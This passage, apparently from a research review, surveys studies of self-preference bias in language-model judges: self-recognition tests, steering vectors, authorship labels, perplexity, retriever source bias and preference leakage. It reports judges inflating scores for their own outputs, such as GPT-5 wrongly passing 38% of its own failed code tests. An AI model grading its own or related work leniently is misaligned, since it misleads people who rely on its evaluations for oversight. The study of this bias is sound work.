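Habitual openings also contributed to high recognition scores. Llama 3 70B tended to start by complimenting the user or expressing excitement about the question, and Claude 3 Opus often said that it could not help, then helped anyway. With answers limited to 100 words, Opus recognised its own 82% of the time when it opened with a compliment or excitement, 75% when it included a refusal and 62% when it had neither. Without such clues, which scientific manuscripts lack, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo scored 51% or 52%.

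Davidson and colleagues did not find the general self-preference that Panickssery and colleagues had reported. They suggest that the difference may come from the summary task, its short and structured texts, the smaller set of models or different model versions. An older test cited by Panickssery and colleagues adds to the inconsistency. Given pairs of ten-sentence fables, GPT-3.5 recognised its own writing better than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 scored below 50%.

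Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested the same question on newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They had ten models each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 texts of about 500 words. They then showed each model every text separately and asked whether it had written it. Since one text in ten was its own, a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones.

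The models also had to name the author from a list of all ten. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, no better than guessing. They attributed 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of them. Some of their printed reasoning suggests why. GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name because it had no record of the model's release. It also attributed a text by Gemini to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", although Gemini used "not merely" the most. Bai and colleagues argue that a model can prefer a text for being its own only if it recognises the text as its own, and that recognition is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of self-preference.

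### A signal that the answers miss

A model can be able to recognise its own writing even when its yes-or-no answers don't show it. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 8% for its own texts and 2% for everyone else's. It answers "no" every time and scores 90% on Bai and colleagues' test, the same as a model that always answers "no" because it cannot tell the texts apart. But its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. GPT-4 was a milder case in the summary experiments. It denied writing almost everything but was still the best of the three models at telling authors apart.

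Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found the same gap with German chat messages. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote messages imitating students', then judged whether messages came from a person or an AI. Under every prompt wording, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI, and Opus at most 14%. But Opus's confidence ratings were more informative than its answers. Given a random AI message and a random human one, Opus rated the AI message as more likely to be AI 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 53% to 73% for GPT-5.4.

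These messages were a hard test because they had at most 25 words and the models had revised some of them to sound less like AI. The question was also whether any AI had written them, which is broader than whether the judge itself had written them. Laubrock found a similar gap in six open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not.

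In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed a small Llama 3 model one text at a time and asked whether it had written each one. (This is Nina Panickssery, not Arjun Panickssery, who led the summary study.) They checked whether the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human one, a measure that a general reluctance to say "yes" does not affect. The model succeeded 57.2%, 61.0% and 65.8% of the time on three collections of texts, and 52.3%, not clearly better than guessing, on a fourth. The base model, the version before training as an assistant, scored between 48% and 51%. Ackerman and Panickssery think the assistant learned what its own writing is like during that training.

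Given two texts to compare, the assistant could tell its own from a human's in all four collections. In three of them it could also tell its own from other models', but mostly by length. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, this ability disappeared or became much weaker. They also tested whether the assistant was relying on perplexity. It found its own texts more predictable than human ones, but its answers barely followed that difference, and it would usually have done better by choosing the more predictable text. So a model's judgement of whether it wrote a text can depend little on how predictable it finds that text.

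The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity on texts it had correctly identified as its own and on texts it had correctly attributed to a person. They subtracted one average from the other to get a vector, a direction in the model's internal activity. When they added the vector strongly enough at the right layers, the model claimed to have written every text, and when they subtracted it, the model denied writing any of them. The model's answers also changed when they applied the vector only while the model was reading the text.

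This makes recognition more plausible as a cause of the preference, because it shows that an internal signal controls what the model claims about authorship. But the experiments dealt only with those claims, so they don't show whether the signal is active, or matters, when the same model rates quality.

### Replacing two words

The summary study proposed disguising a model's text to see whether its preference weakens, and one of its three researchers, Shi Feng, later helped run that test. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had five judges from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and briefly explain each answer. Each judge then chose between its own answer and another model's. The researchers kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, and only verdicts that stayed the same when they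 swapped the order of the answers. DeepSeek-V3's answer was better in 66% of its comparisons, but it chose its own 73% of the time.

Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. In a separate prompt, they asked the judge which of the two answers it had written. Across about 6,700 such cases, the correlation between the judge claiming to have written an answer and preferring it was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.65).

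A judge could produce this correlation without recognising its own writing. Suppose the judge and a rival model are asked why a character leaves a train early. The judge answers that she wanted to find her brother, and the rival answers that she was avoiding the police. If the judge still favours the brother explanation when it rereads the passage, it may choose that answer both when asked which is correct and when asked which is its own. Both choices would then come from its interpretation of the story.

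Changing the text is a better test. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. The judges, especially the stronger ones, then recognised their explanations less often, and they chose the rival's correct answer more often.

The new words might simply have made the explanations worse. To check, the researchers had each judge compare the same answers before and after the change when it had written neither. The change affected judges' choices much more when the altered answers were their own. Thirty human raters also made 2,500 comparisons between original and altered versions and showed no detectable preference.

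This control rules out lower quality as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that the judge recognises its own writing. The judge chose the original words, so the synonyms are probably less predictable to it. The original words would have been less predictable to another model. A judge that favours predictable text would therefore react most strongly to changes in its own answers, even if it didn't recognise them.

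Four additional judges make the problem clearer. For each one, the table gives the overall rate at which it identified its own answer, and the rate at which it chose the rival's correct answer when its own was wrong:

| Judge | Identified its own answer: original | After replacing two words | Chose the correct rival: original | After replacing two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
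| Kimi K2 | 67.0% | 65.9% | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% | 42.8% | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Mistral Small almost never identified its own answer, but it chose its own wrong answer about 73% of the time. Replacing two words made it almost 7 points more accurate, while its recognition rate fell by only about 1 point. If recognition caused the preference, Mistral Small should have been among the least biased of the four models. GPT-OSS recognised its own answers nine times as often and favoured its own mistakes to almost the same extent.

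The researchers also restyled code without changing its behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B chose GPT-3.5's correct program over its own wrong one 22.7% of the time before the restyling and 54.5% after it. Its recognition rate against the same rival hardly moved, from 13.6% to 14.3%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 22 programs, and recognition fell against three of the other five rivals. Still, the results show that restyling can change a model's preference without changing recognition by a similar amount.

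### Making both texts sound like the judge

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the differences in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both texts sounded like the judge. Recognition and self-preference both increased. If the judge had been identifying the author by style, recognition should have fallen towards chance, and self-preference should have fallen with it.

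Their explanation is that, once differences in style are removed, the judge picks the answer whose content it agrees with. This also makes the correlation of 0.63 harder to interpret. If a judge recognises its text more often when both texts are in its own style, it is probably recognising its opinion. Shared beliefs may well cause a judge to prefer a text, whether or not it takes the text to be its own.

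To compare the influence of style and opinion, the researchers swapped the explanations, so that the rival argued for the judge's chosen option and the judge argued for the rival's. The three stronger judges became more willing to choose the rival's correct option when they had written the explanation for it. The two weaker judges instead kept their own wrong option more often when the rival had argued for it. Strong judges are therefore sensitive to how their own model writes and argues. But an explanation can also be more persuasive to the model that wrote it, because it uses the kind of argument that model finds convincing.

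### Telling the judge whose work it is

The effect of recognition is hard to isolate because recognition depends on the same features that might make a text appealing. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the text identical and changing only the label that tells the judge who wrote it.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* goes further by removing the judge's prose. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then rated the 300 sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The sets contained no wording by any model, but each model made characteristic choices. A simple classifier that compared a set with the most similar other sets identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

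The judges' apparent self-preference disappeared in the controlled comparison, which used unlabelled sets and adjusted for the quality of the sets and the leniency of the judges, but this result depends on the analysis. The basic version, with all ten judges, put self-preference at +0.181 points. Excluding the two judges that gave nearly every set the same scores reduced it to +0.003. With all ten judges included, it also stopped being statistically significant once the researchers let the size of the preference vary between judges. The estimated spread between judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points, much larger than the average, so some judges may have favoured their own sets while others marked theirs down.

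The researchers then paired sets that a judge had rated almost equally, one chosen by the judge and one by another model. They labelled each set as "your own selection" in some runs and "another language model" in others. The same set scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, while who had actually chosen it made a difference of only 0.02 points. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for sets labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores for both, but more for the latter.

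A second experiment used research proposals, which are closer to manuscripts. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them all in a similar style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The real author again made no measurable difference. These shifts are small, and simple favouritism would not lower feasibility scores.

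Telling a judge that a text is its own can therefore change the score. In these experiments, however, the label came from the researchers. To have the same effect, recognition would have to produce a belief about authorship as definite as an explicit label, and the story experiment gives no sign that it did. The stories contained model-specific choices that a judge could have noticed, but without labels these had no consistent effect on the scores.

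### Showing and hiding the names

A model's actual name conveys its reputation as well as its identity. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* describes an earlier study in which the label "Claude" raised scores from all three commercial judges and the label "Gemini" lowered them, so even a Gemini judge gave lower scores to text labelled with its own name.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested whether showing the real name of the model that wrote each answer to a medical question affected the bias. In the main experiment, the bias appeared even though the eight judges did not see who had written each answer and were told not to try to work it out. The researchers repeated the test on 200 of the 620 questions with the author model's name on every answer. On those questions, the bias was 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them.

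Showing the names reduced the bias by about 8%. The bias fell for seven of the eight judges, but after correction for multiple tests the individual reduction was statistically significant only for Claude Opus 5. Hiding the names, the obvious safeguard against favouritism, removed none of the bias and may have made it slightly worse.

This need not contradict the 0.43-point effect of labels in the story experiment, because the two measure different things. The medical study compares each judge with other judges who see the same names. If all of them move Claude Opus 5 up the ranking because of its reputation, the gap between its ranking of itself and their ranking of it doesn't change. A judge also has to connect the printed name with itself, which can fail, as it did when GPT-5 dismissed its own name. The phrase "your own selection" doesn't require that connection. Finally, the medical judges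 had eight full answers to compare, whereas the story judges had one set of ready-made sentences and little besides the label to suggest who had chosen them.

The medical study also examined other explanations for the bias that remains when names are hidden. Judges ranked answers by either model from their own developer 1.27 places higher than judges from other developers did. This average includes the judge's own answers, so it cannot separate a preference for the developer's models from self-preference. Without the scoring criteria, the bias was still 1.26 places, on a smaller sample. Longer answers ranked higher, by 1.31 places for each doubling of length, but judges were less biased towards their own answers when those answers were unusually long, so a general preference for length does not explain the bias well.

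The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, the average bias across judges fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Physicians have not finished their review, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher than the panel did.

### Recognition while judging

The best-supported finding is that labelling a text with an author can change the score a judge gives it. This happened with stories and research proposals, and less consistently with news summaries. Whether the score rose or fell depended on the judge, the name and the criterion. Evidence that models can recognise their own writing is mixed. They can often tell their own text from human text when they see both, but they are much worse at telling it from other models' text, especially after researchers equalise length or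 remove stock openings. A judge that can only tell model-written from human-written text could favour all model-written text, but it could not single out its own.

The claim that judges recognise their own text while judging quality is the least supported part of the explanation. None of these experiments observes it directly. Panickssery and colleagues, like Mahbub and Feng, asked about authorship in a separate prompt, which may lead a model to look for clues it would otherwise ignore. Replacing two words comes closest to a test, because it makes a text harder to recognise and then measures the verdict on quality. But the replacement also makes the text less predictable to the judge, and Mistral Small's verdicts changed although it could hardly recognise its own answers even before the replacement.

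A judge can prefer its own writing without recognising it, but recognition may still add to the preference in some strong judges. To test this, researchers could adapt Ackerman and Panickssery's method to find the authorship signal in a judge, remove it while the judge rates quality, and see whether the preference shrinks. They could also remove an unrelated signal of the same size to check whether the preference shrank only because the judge had become worse at judging.

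## Preferring predictable text

A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so a judge that favours predictable text could favour its own writing without recognising it. This could explain why Mistral Small usually backed its own answers when they were wrong, even though it almost never identified them as its own.

### How perplexity works

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how well those predictions matched the tokens that actually came:

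PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(w_i | earlier tokens))

In a text of n tokens, p(w_i | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gave token i based on the tokens before it. Averaging the natural logarithms of these probabilities, changing the sign and taking the exponential gives the perplexity.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −0.693, which average −0.924, so the perplexity is exp(0.924), or about 2.5. This means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between 2.5 equally likely tokens. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, the average is −2.534 and the perplexity is 12.6.

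A couple of unexpected words can noticeably raise the perplexity of a short text. If a model gives each token of a 30-token explanation a probability of 0.4, the perplexity is 2.5. Replacing two of the tokens with synonyms that the model gives a probability of 0.01 each raises the perplexity to 3.2, even if the other 28 probabilities stay the same.

A text's perplexity depends on more than its fluency. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" reads as smoothly as the version with "Canberra", but it has higher perplexity under a model that has learned the right answer. A page that repeats one sentence fifty times has very low perplexity but is a bad page. So a judge that favours low perplexity may be rewarding familiar wording, claims that match what it has learned or an ordinary subject.

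Perplexity also depends on the model and the preceding text. *Fairness or Fluency?* warns that placing a ready-made answer after a question can make the answer's perplexity misleadingly high, because the model would have phrased its reply differently. To avoid this, the researchers had each model answer the question, used GPT-4.1 to fit the ready-made answer into that model's phrasing, and measured perplexity only on the tokens that carried the answer.

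### Why a model finds its own text predictable

A model writes one token at a time, usually picking one to which it assigns a high probability. If it then reads the text in the same context, it calculates the same probabilities, so the text is predictable to it. People choose their words for other reasons, and other models assign somewhat different probabilities.

When a model acts as a judge, its context also includes grading instructions and perhaps a rival answer. These change the probabilities it assigns to its own text, though the text probably stays fairly predictable. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) measured six open models and found that each model's own responses were more predictable to it, on average, than those of other models.

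Text written by one model also tends to be predictable to other models. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared human-written passages with versions that Llama 2 had rewritten. The rewritten versions were more predictable to Llama 3 8B, and also to Qwen3 8B, from a different developer, in all 12 text collections. A judge that favours predictable text would therefore favour model-written text in general, and probably its own most of all.

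### From predictability to a higher score

The explanation needs several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model writes mostly tokens that it considers likely | Follows from how models generate text |
| The finished text has a low perplexity for that model | Measured in open models |
| The judge rates a text higher because its perplexity is low | Conjecture |
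| The judge's own text therefore wins more often than it deserves | Conjecture, since it depends on the step above |

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that a judge might give high-perplexity text lower scores because the text is unfamiliar. Training reduces a model's perplexity on large collections of text, and later on the conversations that developers use to align it with human preferences. High-perplexity text is therefore probably unlike what the model often saw in training, and it may concern a subject the model doesn't fully understand.

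They acknowledge that GPT-4 seems to contradict this, since it knows many subjects well but showed the strongest self-preference in their study. Its disagreements with people were often about style. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the simple list, and GPT-4 preferred its own response. The researchers suggest that advanced models may choose between good responses by how closely they follow the model's own policies. If so, low perplexity could be a side effect, because such responses will also be predictable to the model.

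Another possibility is that judges rely too much on predictability as a clue to quality. Typing errors, garbled sentences and false claims tend to make text less predictable, so predictable text is often better. A judge that has learned this might also prefer the more predictable of two equally good texts.

### Comparing judges with human voters

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that low perplexity causes self-preference, and tested this against human votes. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two models. Eight of the models in the dataset acted as judges. The researchers showed the judges each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results.

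Their measure of bias compares how often a judge agrees with people in two situations. Call the response that people preferred response 1. Y is the number of the response people preferred, Y′ the number of the one the judge preferred, and S the number of the one the judge wrote:

bias = P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1)

A judge's bias is how often it agrees with people when they prefer its response, minus how often it agrees when they prefer the other one. People preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, a rate of 0.945. They preferred the other response in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118, a rate of about 0.425. Its bias was 0.945 − 0.425, or 0.520.

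A judge that guesses on every pair scores 0, so evaluator uncertainty affects this measure less than it affects the methods that Roytburg and colleagues checked. Errors in the human votes are a bigger problem. If GPT-4's response is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs and voters choose the worse response 10% of the time, they will prefer GPT-4's response in 820 pairs, of which it is better in 810. They will prefer the other response in the remaining 180, of which it is better in 90. A judge that never made a mistake would agree with the voters on 98.8% of the 820 pairs and 50% of the 180, so its measured bias would be 0.49 even though it is unbiased.

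GPT-4's real results look similar, since people preferred its response in 88% of these pairs. GPT-4 may still have been biased, but its score of 0.520 probably overstates the bias. Two smaller models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, also showed substantial bias. The other five scored closer to zero, and three of them had negative scores.

To test the role of perplexity, the researchers sorted the pairs of responses into bins by the difference in perplexity between the two responses. In each bin, they counted how often the judge chose response A and how often people did. Four of the six judges they could test leaned towards the more predictable response more strongly than people did. These were Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and a 12-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project.

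They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own response from those that did not. When the difference in perplexity was the same, those four judges chose their own responses about as often as they chose other models' responses. This is the main reason the researchers conclude that low perplexity, not authorship, explains the bias.

The conclusion is untested for GPT-4, by far the most biased judge, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. The models they could test were mostly small ones from 2023 that few people would now use as judges. They added newer Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured predictable responses more strongly than people did. However, Chatbot Arena had no human votes on those models' own responses, so this addition did not test self-preference.

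The results for the four small judges don't fit the explanation well either. All four favoured predictable responses more than people did, and their own responses were more predictable to them than other responses, so all four should have shown self-preference. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B did, but Vicuna-7B scored close to zero and the OpenAssistant model slightly favoured other models' responses.

The evidence is also only a correlation, since the researchers did not change the perplexity of any response to see whether the verdict changed. Predictable responses may differ from surprising ones in length, correctness or tone, and a judge could be reacting to any of these. Length is a plausible cause because later tokens in a long response are easier to predict from the text before them.

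### Answers in different languages

*Fairness or Fluency?* tested the effect of perplexity in a setting where an answer's language was also known to influence the judge. Several judges chose between an English answer and an answer in another language, exactly one of which was correct. Most tended to favour the English answer when the question was in English, even though the prompt told them to ignore language. English is common in training data, so the judges might have favoured English answers only because they were more predictable.

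Perplexity explained part of the preference. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for multilingual judging, the correlation between the difference in log-perplexity and the strength of its preference was between −0.3 and −0.4. Squaring those figures shows that perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

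The researchers compared a statistical model that used only perplexity with one that also used the languages of the answers. Adding the languages improved the predictions most for less common languages such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. They caution that their adjustments to each answer's phrasing may have made the perplexities noisy, which would make perplexity look less important than it is. Still, a judge can apparently react to a text's language directly, as well as to the language's effect on perplexity. Something similar could be true of a model's style.

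### Testing length, perplexity and recognition on the same texts

Recognition, length and perplexity are hard to compare across studies that use different judges and tasks. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested all three on the same texts in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families each wrote responses and judged those of all twelve. The judge read one response and one criterion and decided whether the response met it, rather than choosing between responses.

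The texts came from three collections. IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with tests for the finished code. HealthBench has medical conversations with criteria written by people, many of which are matters of judgment. These criteria have no answer key, so the researchers treated the majority vote of five large models, one from each family, as the correct answer. That probably hides some bias, because each judge's own family had a vote.

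The researchers measured how often the judge marked a criterion as met when the response had failed it. They divided this error rate for the judge's own responses by its average error rate for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. General leniency raises both rates, so it largely cancels out.

GPT-5 had the most extreme result. Its programs failed 337 tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38%. It wrongly passed only 1.9% of the failures by models from other families, a ratio of about 20. On code, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. On the medical conversations, six clearly overrated their own responses and four underrated them. GPT-5 scored its own medical responses about 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would explain.

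Strong models' mistakes may simply be harder to spot, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only tests that both GPT-5's program and another model's program had failed. The ratio fell to 12.3 against Qwen3 235B, 7.1 against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, with just over 200 tests each. GPT-5's errors also misled other judges. When the largest judge from each family voted on the programs, the majority was still 4.18 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of models from other families. The smaller gpt-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5's failures (a ratio of 8.95) than towards its own (5.97).

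Pombal and colleagues then recalculated the ratio for texts grouped by length, by perplexity, or by whether the judge claimed to have written them. The length test covers all twelve judges, and the other two tests cover the nine whose internal probabilities the researchers could obtain.

| Texts compared | Instructions (IFEval) | Medical conversations (HealthBench) | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
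| Judge's shortest quarter | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Judge's longest quarter | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
| Most predictable quarter | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Own text that the judge claimed | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Own text that the judge did not claim | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

If low perplexity fully explained self-preference, judges should treat their own texts and other models' texts alike when both are very predictable. They didn't on code, where the ratio was 1.48 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). On medical conversations, the excess was statistically clear but only 3%. On instructions there was no excess, but judges showed little self-preference on that task to begin with. The less predictable quarters contain too few of the judges' own texts to test this.

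The comparison is also coarse. Each judge's own texts are about a twelfth of the total, so if nearly all of them fall into the most predictable quarter, they make up about a third of it, probably the most predictable third. The judge's texts could therefore still have lower perplexity than the others in that quarter, and this could contribute to the 1.48. The result is evidence against perplexity as the whole explanation, but perplexity could still be part of it.

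Separating texts by whether the judge claimed to have written them gives a sharper split in ratings, at least on code. Judges overrated the programs they claimed and were harsher on the programs they did not claim than on other models' work. Pombal and colleagues describe the split as clean, but the confidence intervals overlap on instructions. On medical conversations, judges showed almost no preference for text they claimed, and the gap comes from their harsher ratings of text they did not claim.

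Davidson and colleagues found that models tend to identify the text they judge best as their own, so the split doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. A judge that finds a program poor may both deny writing it and give it a low score, which would explain the ratio of 0.72. One could check how a judge scores other models' programs that it mistakes for its own. If it is equally generous to those, its generosity doesn't depend on who wrote the program.

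Length had the largest effect on code, where the ratio rose from 0.90 for the judges' shortest programs to 5.32 for their longest. The researchers attribute this to longer texts being harder to evaluate. Asking the judge to think harder did not lower the ratio. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.98 on instructions at its default setting, and between 1.55 and 1.63 when the setting specified how much to reason.

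### Search systems that favour model-written text

Search systems rank text without writing it, so they offer another way to study the same question. Many use neural retrievers, which turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and rank passages by how well the lists match. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers rank model-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a preference they called source bias. Wang and colleagues later proposed that retrievers favour these passages because of their low perplexity.

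Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested whether the preference came from perplexity or from fine-tuning. Earlier studies had examined finished retrievers, most of them trained on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with passages labelled as relevant. Xion and Nejdl compared retrievers before and after that training, using searches over a mixture of human passages and Llama 2 rewrites of them.

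Before training on MS MARCO, the retrievers had no consistent preference. One retriever, Contriever, ranked the correct human-written passage first for 27.7% of queries about scientific claims and the correct model-written passage first for 22.7%. After training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%, and seven of the eight combinations of retriever and text collection favoured model-written passages.

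Three of those eight combinations had favoured model-written passages more strongly before training, so training didn't always increase that preference. Three of the four retrievers also became much worse at finding the correct passage in at least one collection, which makes their preferences harder to interpret. A further experiment with Contriever is more convincing, because changing the training examples reversed its preference. After training on human passages that answer everyday questions, it put the correct human passage first for 41.7% of queries and the model-written one first for 14.6%. After training on model-written versions of the same passages, the figures were 22.1% and 36.7%.

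Perplexity was a poor predictor of the rankings. Xion and Nejdl attached a word-predicting component to each retriever to measure how predictable each passage was to that retriever. They then checked how often the retriever scored the more predictable of two matching passages as more relevant. The rate was near or below 50%, and for Contriever on scientific claims it was 42.2%. It should have been well above 50% if perplexity drove the preference. However, the component came from a model without the retriever's later training, so its estimates may be poor.

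Huang and colleagues extended the comparison to 13 retrievers and 14 text collections. All five retrievers trained mainly on labelled examples favoured model-written passages in every collection, though not every difference was statistically significant. Retrievers without such training had mixed preferences, and three of them moved towards model-written text when the researchers trained them on MS MARCO. Model-written passages were often shorter, but lengthening them did not reverse the preference.

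Passages labelled relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more predictable, and use slightly more specific vocabulary, than the other passages. Model-written passages differ from human passages in the same two ways. The researchers therefore suggest that a retriever trained to pick out relevant passages may learn to favour features that model-written text also has.

They tested this by changing the examples that the retriever learned to rank low. When those examples also came from passages labelled relevant to some query, they differed less in style from the examples it learned to rank high. The average preference for model-written text was then 0.023, compared with 0.097 with the usual training examples, on a scale where 1 means that model-written passages fill all of the top five places. But this retriever was also worse at finding relevant passages.

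Perplexity itself was only weakly correlated with the scores, at between −0.021 and −0.033 across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, so it accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Xion and Nejdl also found no consistent advantage for the more predictable passage when they compared passages with the same meaning, where even a small advantage could decide the order. Both studies suggest that the retriever learned its preferences from its training examples. Perplexity is at best a rough sign of the features it learned to favour.

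Retrievers are usually much smaller than the models people use as judges, and they don't follow grading instructions, so these results may not carry over to judges. But the results do show that a program can come to prefer model-written text without having written any of it or being able to recognise an author.

### Easy reading and human trust

People also respond to how easily they can take in a text, which psychologists call processing fluency. They tend to believe a statement more readily when it is easy to read or familiar. A judge's preference for predictable text may be only superficially similar. How easily a person reads a text depends on things like typeface, sentence length and prior knowledge, whereas perplexity depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to tokens.

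Wataoka and colleagues found that the judges' choices followed perplexity more closely than human voters' choices did. But they measured how predictable each response was to the judge, not how easy it was for the voter to read, so the judges would look more biased even if judges and people were equally drawn to text that suits them.

The retrievers' preference may also come partly from the people who labelled passages in MS MARCO. They may have tended to choose passages that were easy to read, and retrievers could then have learned to favour similar text. But the passages they chose could also be more predictable for a simpler reason, such as coming from better-edited web pages.

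## What models share from training

Language models from different companies tend to assign high probability to each other's text, and when used as judges they often rate it highly. This is probably because they were trained on much of the same material. If so, a model used as a judge should rate almost any model's writing above a person's, but its own writing only slightly above another model's.

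### How models come to write alike

Companies first train a model on a large collection of web pages, and different companies collect many of the same pages. They rarely publish the full list, so outsiders can't measure the overlap. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested 53 models from 13 developers, partly by having them translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back. The scores closely followed each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (a correlation of 0.86, with the shares on a logarithmic scale). This suggests that web data shapes the abilities of many companies' models in similar ways, though it doesn't show that the models share a taste in prose.

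Overlapping web data may contribute indirectly to a preference for model-written text. Models trained on the same pages will assign high probability to many of the same words, so one model's text will tend to be predictable to the others. This may be why Llama 2's rewrites were more predictable to Qwen3 than the human originals were. The overlap can't fully explain the preference, because people wrote most of those pages.

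Companies then use preference training with broadly similar aims, which probably makes their models more alike in what they write and what they rate highly as judges.

Developers can also train a model on text that another model wrote. For example, they can ask a strong model thousands of questions and train a small assistant on the answers. The small model may then learn the strong model's phrasing and formatting along with its knowledge.

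### Training one model on another's answers

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether a judge favours models trained on its text. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. They started from versions without assistant training, since that training might already have included other models' text.

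Students of different teachers then answered the same questions, and the teachers judged which answers were better. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, but in only 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, so the student's win rate with its own teacher as judge is 20% higher than its average. The researchers make the same calculation for Gemini's student and average the two results to get a preference leakage score, here 20%.

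The table gives the scores, averaged over two sets of test questions:

| Teachers that also acted as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

In four of the six comparisons, the students had learned something from their teachers that the teachers rewarded as judges. The score doesn't show which judge favored its own student, though. If GPT-4o were neutral and gave each student 50%, while Gemini gave its own student 70%, the score would still be about 21%.

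Every high score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave the students almost the same win rates, even though each model had taught one of the students. This could be because they share preferences that Gemini 1.5 Flash doesn't, but judges that couldn't tell the students apart would also produce scores near zero.

The effect was strongest in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up features that recur throughout the training text, such as its format. When the researchers mixed a teacher's answers with text by people or other models, the leakage grew with the teacher's share. They also report that judges struggled to recognise their students' text, so recognition is unlikely to explain the preference.

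### Products, papers and films

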